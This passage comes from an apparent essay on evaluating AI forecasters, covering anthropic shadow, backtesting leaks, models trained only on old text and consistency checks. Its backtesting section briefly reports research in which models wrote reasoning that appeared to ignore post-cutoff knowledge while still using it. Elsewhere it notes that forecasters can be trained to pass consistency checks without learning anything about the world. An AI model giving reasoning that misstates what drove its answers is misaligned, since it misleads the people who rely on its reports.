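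A defender might suggest rewarding good results instead of accurate forecasts. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that a decision-maker can get an honest recommendation from a single expert this way, without choosing at random. If the government pays the adviser only when the war ends, the adviser does best by recommending talks. But the adviser would earn just as much by claiming that talks had a 99% chance of success.

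Boeken and colleagues show that a small bonus for accuracy can correct the forecast for the chosen option if the decision-maker knows that the options differ by at least a certain amount. The forecasts for rejected options remain untested.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests another approach, which is to score forecasts of something the judge can observe whichever option is chosen. For example, the manager could give both developers a trial task and ask the experts to forecast the results. This works well when such a trial exists and resembles the real job, but it would be hard to find one for a war.

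### Disasters that leave no scorer

If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. A forecaster who always gives extinction a 0% chance will have a perfect record whenever anyone checks. In the formula for scores that count an event *w* times, *w* is zero for extinction, so a forecaster scores best by reporting 0% whatever the true risk.

Survival may also distort what people learn from the past. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, consider a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. About 500 have no eruption, and of the 500 that do, people survive on 50. Survivors therefore find a past eruption on only 50 of 550 planets, or 9%. If they take this as the true chance of an eruption, they underestimate that chance by a factor of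 5.5.

The "anthropic shadow" is the set of past catastrophes that we could not observe because they would have prevented our existence. "Anthropic Shadow: Observation Selection Effects and Human Extinction Risks" concludes that we should have no confidence in probabilities estimated from history for events that would certainly kill everyone. The paper focuses on natural risks, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, whose frequency scientists have estimated from traces on Earth.

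Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no such bias, because survival is itself evidence that the risk is low. To see how this works, add 1,000 safer planets, where the chance of an eruption is only 10%:

| | Safer planets | Dangerous planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 900 | 500 |
| Eruption, people survive | 10 | 50 |
| Eruption, people die | 90 | 450 |

Someone who finds no eruption in their planet's past has odds of 900 to 500 of being on a safer planet. The odds would be the same if eruptions were harmless, since the chance of no eruption is 90% on a safer planet and 50% on a dangerous one. Someone who finds an eruption has odds of 10 to 50, which are also what they would be if eruptions were harmless. Survivors on dangerous planets see too few eruptions, but those planets also have fewer survivors, and the two effects cancel.

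The main disagreement is whether people may count their own survival as evidence. In a 2005 paper that Thomas quotes, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued that observers would find themselves on a planet that had been spared, however often disasters sterilized planets. Thomas replies that what matters is the evidence people have, even if they could not have had different evidence.

Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and whose existence never depended on it. The Martian can take the record at face value, and he argues that a person on Earth with the same information should draw the same conclusion. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, likewise accepts that survivors see fewer catastrophes on average but disputes that this biases their estimates.

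Thomas's argument seems stronger, though it may not persuade someone who thinks observers must take their own existence for granted. Even if he is right, his argument barely helps a judge evaluate forecasts of extinction. An uneventful century is still weak evidence about rare events, and a long geological record provides almost no evidence about new technologies. Forecasters also still have an incentive to say 0%.

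### Near-misses

A defender can propose scoring forecasts of near-misses, such as false alarms at missile-warning centers. Near-misses happen more often than catastrophes, and people survive to record them. Scoring these forecasts would show whether a forecaster understands some of the steps that could lead to a catastrophe.

Scoring forecasts of false alarms leaves out the chance that a near-miss becomes a catastrophe. Suppose two forecasters both expect one serious false alarm every ten years. One thinks each alarm has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a nuclear war that ends humanity, and the other thinks 1 in 1,000. Their yearly risks from false alarms are about 1% and 0.01%, but their forecasts of false alarms get identical scores. When an alarm ends peacefully, that outcome is only about 11% more likely under the lower estimate than under the higher one.

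The judge could also score forecasts of intermediate steps, such as whether an alarm reaches the president. That would test more of each forecaster's reasoning, but nobody could record an outcome that tests the final step to extinction.

For some risks, scientists can study the cause directly. Ćirković and colleagues note that searches for asteroids near Earth now matter more than counts of old craters for estimating the risk of an impact. A judge could compare a forecast of an impact with the results of such a search, but would then be using more than outcomes to evaluate it.

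## Does accuracy on short-run questions carry over to long-run ones?

Even when someone will be around to record an outcome, it may come decades too late to help anyone choose a forecaster today. So if an AI forecaster has done well on questions that resolved within months, people trust its forecasts for 2050 as well.

A short-run record is a guide to long-run accuracy only if it reflects skill, which can take hundreds of questions to establish. That skill also has to help over longer periods. Much of short-run forecasting is finding the latest news and remembering that little changes in three months, and neither habit is much use for questions about 2050. Finally, the distant outcome has to be predictable, or even the best forecaster will do no better than someone who knows the base rate.

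A simple formula shows what is missing. Let *ρ* be the correlation, across forecasters, between skill on short-run questions and skill on long-run ones. Let *R* be the share of the variation in short-run scores that comes from skill and not luck. If the relationship is a straight line, a forecaster who scores *z* standard deviations above average in the short run has:

expected long-run skill = *ρ* × √*R* × *z*

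If *ρ* and *R* are both 0.5, a forecaster who scores two standard deviations above average on short-run questions is, on average, only 0.7 standard deviations above average on long-run ones. Asking more short-run questions brings *R* closer to 1 but doesn't help researchers estimate *ρ*, for which they need forecasters with a record on both short-run and long-run questions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

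The 2022 tournament on long-term risks to humanity was partly an attempt to collect such records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a plan to compare participants' accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050. The participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

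By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to luck. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

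But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A good score on such questions may mostly show that a forecaster expects things to go on as before, which could be a serious weakness in forecasts that span several decades.

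Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
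| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four questions were independent, a gambler who followed the experts and bet at the superforecasters' odds would have turned $1 into about $65. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are nearly a single surprise. A gambler who split the dollar equally among them would have finished with $2.92, which is the safer measure of the evidence because it is valid however closely the outcomes are linked.

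On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, but this time the superforecasters came closer. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters' results on AI and hydrogen are both consistent with a tendency to expect slow change in technology in general. So which group looks more skilled depends on the mix of questions about AI and hydrogen.

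The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants took a particular view of long-term risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and risk estimates were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So a judge who listened only to the most accurate participants would get roughly the same risk estimates as one who listened to everybody. These correlations don't measure *ρ*, because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100.

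The study could have missed a weak correlation. With 169 people, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, and measuring accuracy with only 38 questions makes any real correlation look smaller. The long-run estimates may be unreliable too. A commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed out that when the public gave extinction risks as odds instead of percentages, the estimates were about a million times lower.

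The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Researchers can score forecasts made long ago instead of waiting for new long-run forecasts to resolve. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that old forecasts are often too vague to judge or depend on information no longer available. Some are precise enough to score, such as a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, which was slightly too high. But few old forecasts included probabilities.

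Philip Tetlock collected long-range forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them once 25 years had passed. The forecasters had estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. They spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points.

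The table compares the Brier scores of specialists, other forecasters and a rule that always gives the base rate. The rule has an unfair advantage, because the researchers worked out the base rates after the fact.

| Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
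| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Even at 25 years, both groups beat the base rate on both topics. The nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to the rest. For other forecasters, the averages were 52% and 13%. This is evidence against the view that forecasting decades ahead is hopeless, at least for things that change slowly. Tetlock and colleagues chose such topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance of succeeding.

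The table also seems to show skill carrying over. The nuclear specialists were ahead at both 5 and 25 years, while the border specialists had no advantage at any range. However, the three periods overlap. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, which counts in favor of anyone who in 1997 had given it a high probability for any of the three periods. Since a person's probability for 25 years can't be lower than their probability for 5, someone who was right about Pakistan in the short run was bound to be right in the long run too.

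All the nuclear "yes" outcomes come from India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers' significance test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate observations, so it makes the specialists' advantage look more certain than it is.

In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists said 5% over 10 years and 11% over 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists have the better scores, though a single nuclear attack before 2007 would have reversed that. But the two groups gave almost the same forecasts over 100 years, 40% and 42%, so their records don't help anyone choose an estimate for the period through 2097.

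### Backtesting

Researchers can also test an AI forecaster on events that have already happened, which is called backtesting. In 2026, they might ask a model to forecast a 2025 election using only what people knew in 2024, and score the answer the same day. This is hard to do with people, who remember the result, but a language model's knowledge is supposed to end at its training cutoff, the date of the latest text it learned from.

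The test is valid only if the model gets no information about the outcome. Karger and colleagues avoid such leaks by asking only about future events, but Paleka and colleagues show that it is hard to keep the answers out of a backtest.

#### Training data

A model's training data may include events after its official cutoff date. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 at first answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the meeting's correct place and date, November 15. The answer may have been a guess, since the press had discussed a possible meeting in October, but the example shows why a model's own account of its knowledge is poor evidence.

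Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work either. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a study from January 2026, tested instructions such as "use only knowledge available before January 1, 2023". It found that models could write reasoning that seemed to follow the instruction while their forecasts still benefited from later knowledge, so a judge can't detect the leak just by reading the reasoning.

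*FinForesight* (2026) tested models on financial forecasts and found that they scored higher on events from before their training cutoff than on later ones in 25 of 27 comparisons.

#### Search results

Most AI forecasters search the web, and date limits on search engines are unreliable. A page may keep its original date after someone updates it, or show recent headlines beside an old article. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese peace group Nihon Hidankyo with results limited to before October 2024, they found a page dated January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

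Even when old pages haven't been changed, search results can reveal information about later events, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned pages about US politics, a connection few people would have made before the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

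Removing pages that mention later events helps, but it can also make the test too easy. If a news site published a false report and later corrected it, the filter removes the page, so the forecaster never sees the report that might have misled it at the time. A frozen archive avoids this because it keeps pages as they were when they were captured. *Hindcast* (2026) replays questions from prediction markets and lets models search monthly snapshots of Reddit.

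*FinForesight* compared backtests of US financial forecasts with live forecasts of events that had not yet happened. With an ordinary search tool, the average gap between the scores was 0.12. Limiting the search to documents available at the time and filtering the results reduced the gap to 0.03.

#### Question selection

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster given this question in a 2025 backtest can work out that the answer is no. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer were yes, nobody could know it yet.

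Questions written from news reports cause a different problem, because the question itself can give away the answer. Dai and colleagues generated a set this way, including one question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think of asking this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on part of the set without giving it any news. On later four-choice questions, it was right up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

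Even a perfect backtest of a current model would provide little evidence about long-run forecasting, because it can cover only the time between the model's training cutoff and today. That window is usually only months long, and Paleka and colleagues found that it was shrinking.

### Models that have read only old text

Researchers need a model whose training text contains nothing about the decades covered by a backtest, and some have begun to build such models. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a language model trained only on text published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, whose training text ends before the First World War. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several other model families, including one with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946 and one with a new version for every year from 1999 to 2024.

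A model whose training text ends in 1930 could in principle give probabilities for events over the next 95 years, and a judge could score them all immediately. So far, researchers have mostly done a simpler test, measuring how much probability a model assigns to a short description of an event. Luo and colleagues did this for 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. For models trained on old text, the probabilities fell around each model's cutoff and stayed lower, but for a modern model they did not. Talkie's makers, quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, report that its drop was largest for events in the 1950s and 1960s and then leveled off.

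These results suggest that the cutoffs mostly work, but the results don't measure forecasting skill. A description can be surprising because it contains new words, even if the event was easy to foresee. Style alone affects such models. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%.

The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers described a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. A few answers can't show whether the model's probabilities are accurate.

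#### Weak models and remaining leaks

Old-text models are still weak, mainly because there is so little old text to learn from. Luo and colleagues asked them about well-known events from before their cutoffs. Talkie gave the right year and some correct details for 34.5% of the events, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2%. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Chronologic* that these models were the best at judging which of several passages fits a historical context, but did much worse than commercial models when they had to write an answer. If such a model forecasts badly, the reason may be that the model is poor, not that the future was unpredictable.

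Some knowledge from after the cutoff still gets into these models. Talkie could name the US president of 1936. TypewriterLM had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Luo and colleagues traced to a periodical that a library had filed under the year its first volume appeared. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that Talkie's makers avoided modern AI tools for reading scanned pages because these can insert present-day facts into old documents. Direct questions now reveal few leaks, with at most 0.9% of answers about events after the cutoff showing any real knowledge of them. But hidden knowledge can improve a forecast without appearing in the answer, as *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found with modern models.

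#### What the test could show

The most useful result would be an estimate of *ρ*. Researchers could build many old-text forecasters that differ in size, training and instructions, then score each one on questions that resolved within a year of its cutoff and on others that took 25 years to resolve. If the forecasters that did best over one year also did best over 25, that would be the first direct evidence that an AI forecaster's short-run accuracy carries over to long-run questions. The same data would show how quickly accuracy declines over longer horizons.

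The test would still cover only one history. There have been only four separate 25-year periods since 1913, and two world wars, a depression and the Cold War affected many questions at once. The researchers also know how everything turned out, so they could easily favor questions about things that happened, or keep adjusting their instructions until a model predicted the Second World War. They can reduce the first risk by asking the same question about every country, or by using questions that people asked at the time.

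Training a model on the outcomes of past questions raises a similar difficulty. In a comment on *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, a 2024 post by FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters, a reader suggested training a model on pre-2014 data, then scoring and improving its forecasts for the following decade. FutureSearch replied that the model would probably learn partly how to forecast and partly just what happened in that decade.

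Researchers can't run this test on a modern model, because its training data includes the answers. They would have to assume that a *ρ* estimated from small models with 1913 or 1930 cutoffs also holds for a much more capable model with web search. That assumption seems reasonable for slow processes such as population growth, but much more doubtful for the effects of a new technology.

### Intermediate milestones

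A judge can also score forecasts of events on the way to the distant outcome. In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that forecasters of advanced AI have few resolved forecasts to learn from, and they recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones. They also suggest observable triggers for revising plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research or completing several-week software projects without human help.

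As with near-misses, a milestone helps a judge compare two forecasters only if they disagree about it. In a project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people with opposing views on AI looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptical group put it at 0.12%.

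Suppose both groups give some milestone a 50% chance. The concerned group puts the risk of catastrophe at 36% if the milestone happens and 4% if it doesn't, for an overall risk of 20%. The skeptics put it at 0.22% and 0.02%, for an overall risk of 0.12%. If the milestone happens, both groups become more worried, but their estimates still differ by a factor of more than 160. Because both groups gave the milestone the same chance, the outcome gives a judge no evidence about which group to believe.

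In the 2022 tournament, the participants who were most and least concerned about AI mostly agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, although they disagreed widely about the risk of extinction.

Suppose the concerned group gives the milestone a 60% chance and the skeptics give it 20%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 3 to 1 in favor of the concerned group. This is evidence about how fast AI is developing. It supports their forecast of a catastrophe only to the extent that people who are right about the speed are also right about the danger, which the milestone doesn't test.

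Milestones can also become less informative. Sarma and colleagues point out that leading AI benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, partly because developers train for them. A high score may then mean less than forecasters expected when the question was written.

### Questions that resolve early

Scoring long-range questions as they resolve gives a judge results sooner, but the questions that resolve early are not a random sample. A question about whether something will happen by 2036 can resolve as "yes" at any time, but it can resolve as "no" only at the deadline, unless the event becomes impossible first.

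If 100 unrelated questions are each about an event with a 20% chance of happening within ten years and a steady risk throughout, about four of the events will have happened after two years. Only those questions will have resolved, all of them as "yes".

| Brier score (lower is better) | Questions resolved after 2 years | All questions after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
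| Always says 90% | 0.01 | 0.65 |

After two years, the forecaster who exaggerates seems almost perfect, and the one who is right looks worse than someone who always says 50%. The bias is reversed for questions about whether something will last. A question about whether a government will survive until 2036, for example, can resolve early only as "no".

This affects real tests. Halawi and colleagues' backtesting set includes a question on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which was included only because the war had already started. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that set had resolved early like this. In another set, by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew when they had resolved.

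The Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament has the same problem. It asked in which year AI would win a gold medal, so it could resolve by mid-2025 only if AI had already won one. Participants who expected this to take much longer could lose points by then but couldn't gain any. The superforecasters' 2.3% was still a poor forecast, but the question should count for less than one about a test score on a fixed date, where forecasts could have turned out either too high or too low.

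Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only once enough time has passed to confirm any of its possible answers. In practice, the judge waits until the deadline and then scores all the questions that share it, including those that resolved years earlier. Forecasters can also give a separate probability for each of several dates, such as 2028, 2031 and 2036, so the judge can score some forecasts fairly before the last deadline. Waiting for each deadline removes the bias, but until 2036 the judge can test only the shorter-range forecasts.

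## Can forecasts be checked against each other before anything happens?

A judge can look for contradictions between forecasts years before their outcomes are known. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 10% chance that some event happens by 2030 and, in a separate session, a 7% chance that the same event happens by 2040. Anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2040, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. Because it is lower, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

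A consistency check tests whether forecasts on logically related questions obey the rules of probability. The judge needs only the forecasts and the logical relations between the questions, so the check works even if nobody ever sees the outcomes.

### A bet that can't lose

A gambler can profit from the contradiction. At the AI's odds, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens by 2030 costs 10 cents, and the same ticket for 2040 costs 7 cents. The gambler sells the first ticket, buys the second and has 3 cents left over.

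| When the event happens | Pays on the 2030 ticket | Collects on the 2040 ticket | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | $1 | $1 | $0.03 |
| From 2031 to 2040 | nothing | $1 | $1.03 |
| Later or never | nothing | nothing | $0.03 |

Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss a Dutch book. In 1937 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts allow a sure loss exactly when no probability distribution fits them all. Forecasts that do fit some distribution are called coherent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, stresses that the theorem works in both directions. A judge who has searched every combination of bets and found no sure profit can learn nothing more about those forecasts from the rules of probability.

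The sure profit also measures error in the forecasts. Whatever the true chances are, the two forecasts miss them by at least 3 percentage points in total, so at least one is off by 1.5 points or more. This is true even though the AI has no money at stake and a person in its place could refuse to bet.

### Ten checks

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) introduced this method to find mistakes when nobody can grade an AI's answers, and tested it on chess positions, legal judgments and forecasts. In one inconsistency, GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse.

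Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the idea into an automatic test:

1. They collected 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and had software write 1,000 more from news articles. All of these questions resolved between May and August 2024, so the researchers could also score accuracy.
2. A language model combined the questions into related sets, such as A, B and "both A and B". It also rated how relevant the questions were to each other, to avoid asking about SpaceX's value if Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40%.
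3. Another call to a language model rejected sets without the intended logical relation, for instance when a "negation" didn't exactly reverse the original question.
4. The forecaster answered each question separately, and software compared the answers with the relevant rule.

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same probability |
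| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
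| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) |

The 2030 and 2040 forecasts fail the consequence rule.

### How large is a contradiction?

Small contradictions are unavoidable, since an AI may give 48% on one run and 50% on the next. A judge needs to measure how large a contradiction is in a way that works for all ten rules. A gambler's profit at fixed odds doesn't work as the measure, because a gambler with a sure profit could make unlimited money by buying unlimited tickets.

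Paleka and colleagues imagine a market maker who uses the AI's forecasts as opening prices and moves the price with every trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from *f* to *p* earns log *p* − log *f* if the event happens and log(1 − *p*) − log(1 − *f*) if it doesn't. This profit equals the log score of *p* minus the log score of *f*. The arbitrage measure is the largest total profit the trader can guarantee, which is also the largest lead in total log score that a rival forecaster could guarantee over the AI.

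For negation there is an exact formula. If the AI gives *a* to an event and *b* to its negation:

arbitrage measure = −2 log[√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)]

For forecasts of 50% and 60%, the measure is about 0.01, which the trader gets by moving the prices to about 45% and 55%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to a total 10 points away from 100%, but their measure is 0.057 because the log score penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily.

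The researchers count a set as failed if the measure is at least 0.01. Suppose an AI gives a ceasefire a 50% chance, elections a 40% chance if there is a ceasefire, and both a 30% chance. The first two forecasts imply a 20% chance of both. The measure for this set is 0.013, so it fails.

### Do consistent forecasters score better?

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini and three sizes of Llama 3.1. They tested some of them both with and without instructions to reason step by step. Most of these forecasters answered 500 sets of questions for each check, or 5,000 in total, while the more expensive o1-preview answered 50 per check. The analysis excluded forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, leaving 14 for the platform questions and 12 for the news questions.

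The table gives the correlation across forecasters between the arbitrage measure and the Brier score. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The last two columns show how often o1-mini failed on the platform questions and whether answering 50% to everything would pass.

| Check | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini failures | Always 50% passes? |
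|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | yes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% | yes |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% | yes |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% | yes |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% | yes |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% | yes |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% | no |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | no |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% | no |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% | yes |
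| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | | |

A second measure, which counts how many standard deviations a set of forecasts is from obeying the rule, gave higher overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

These numbers are encouraging but imprecise. With 14 forecasters, the 95% confidence interval around 0.62 runs from about 0.13 to 0.87. With 12, the interval around 0.49 includes zero. Both intervals are too narrow, because several of the forecasters are the same model with different instructions. The news questions are also a poor test of accuracy because they can give away their answers, as Paleka and colleagues later warned.

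Part of the correlation exists because more capable models do better at most things. The error rate on MMLU, a test made up of exam questions, also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. So the arbitrage measure was only slightly better than a general knowledge test at predicting which forecasters were accurate.

### Newer models

AI forecasters have improved a lot, but they still contradict themselves. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 with web search answered ForecastBench questions and their negations. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but their total was typically off by about 22 percentage points (the squared gap averaged 0.047). The measured inconsistency also depends on how researchers obtain the probability. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026),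 a Qwen model's violation of the negation rule was 0.293 when the researchers read the probability from the model's first word and 0.122 when the model stated a number.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. Each model saw 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and gave probabilities for 14 related events the next day. One model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to one or the other.

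The measure is the largest sure profit the gambler can make with total stakes of at most $1, which in that case is 1.1 cents. Average profits ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model more than a year old, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The ranking by coherence was close to the ranking by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Coherence also separated the models much better than accuracy did. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in coherence and only 32 in Brier score. This helps a judge with few resolved questions, provided that more coherent models are also more accurate. That may be more likely than usual for stock returns, because carefully counting past returns gives answers that are both coherent and reasonably accurate. Questions about wars or elections have no such simple method. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training.

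Irrelevant details can make forecasts less coherent. When the researchers added a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%, GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts contradicted each other significantly more.

The judge also has to ask each question in a separate conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers can make the new ones add up, and the check then mainly tests arithmetic. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on sets of related questions based on ForecastBench. When the models answered in separate conversations, more than half the sets were incoherent in almost every comparison. When they answered in one conversation, 10% of the sets were incoherent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in 30 for Gemma 4.

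Forecasters that split a question among several models have the same problem internally. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes four models that each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the year's largest IPO by a US AI startup. The sectors covered every possibility, but the four probabilities added up to 250%.

### Coherent and wrong

Someone who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks but fails the conditional, chained conditional and "but" checks. FutureSearch therefore slightly overstates such a forecaster's consistency in calling it "perfectly consistent and useless". The three failed checks had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. But, as with calibration, a forecaster can pass all ten without any knowledge of the subject. It can treat every event as an independent coin toss and do the arithmetic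 correctly, with 25% for "both" and 75% for "either".

A judge would easily notice a forecaster who gives everything a 50% chance. FutureSearch argues that if each forecast also has to look reasonable, it takes effort to be consistent but wrong, because the errors must be coordinated across all the forecasts. It also found that more consistent agents were better forecasters.

But one mistaken assumption can easily make many reasonable-looking forecasts wrong in the same direction. In the 2022 tournament on long-term risks, superforecasters underestimated AI progress on all four questions about it. Forecasters can also commit to a single scenario, like the one Paleka and colleagues describe who picks a winner of the 2024 US presidential election in 2023, then forecasts everything about 2025 as if that candidate were certain to win. Such forecasts can be perfectly coherent but are badly wrong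 half the time.

Checking forecasts for coherence helps even less with disagreements about distant risks. In the earlier example, where both sides gave an AI milestone a 50% chance, each side's forecasts satisfy the expected evidence rule exactly, even though one side puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 20% and the other at 0.12%.

### Training forecasters to be consistent

If consistency and accuracy go together, training a model to be more consistent might also make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried a simple version of this idea without any training. Their system asked GPT-4o mini a set of related questions, worked out the prices that would give a trader the largest sure profit, and used those prices as its new forecasts. This reduced contradictions on the checks the system used, but it didn't reliably improve the Brier score or the results on other checks.

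Yuan and colleagues used 1,587 resolved ForecastBench questions to compare several ways of correcting the GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers. The last column combines the negation rule with the rule that the probabilities of a complete list of alternatives must add up to 100%.

| Method | Brier score | Reduction in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell GPT-5.1 to make the forecasts consistent | 4.0% worse | 100% |
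| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | 2.8% better | 100% |
| Average ten runs of each question | 6.6% better | 42% |
| Train a model to reconcile forecasts, using the reasoning behind them | 9.3% better | 86% |
| The same, without the reasoning | 2.7% better | 82% |
| The same, with the reasoning but no penalty for contradictions | 9.7% better | 52% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction did less for accuracy than averaging ten runs. Dropping the penalty for contradictions did not significantly change accuracy, while dropping the reasoning eliminated most of the gain. So the improvement came mainly from weighing the evidence behind the forecasts, and consistency added little.

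There is some evidence that training for accuracy improves consistency. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which training on outcomes reduced contradictions, even though the training didn't target them.

A judge should be cautious when a developer has trained a forecaster on the same checks, because the forecaster may have learned to make its answers consistent with each other without learning anything about the world. Paleka and colleagues suggest using a second AI during training to look for new checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. A judge can also keep some types of check out of training.

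### Why failing a check reveals more than passing one

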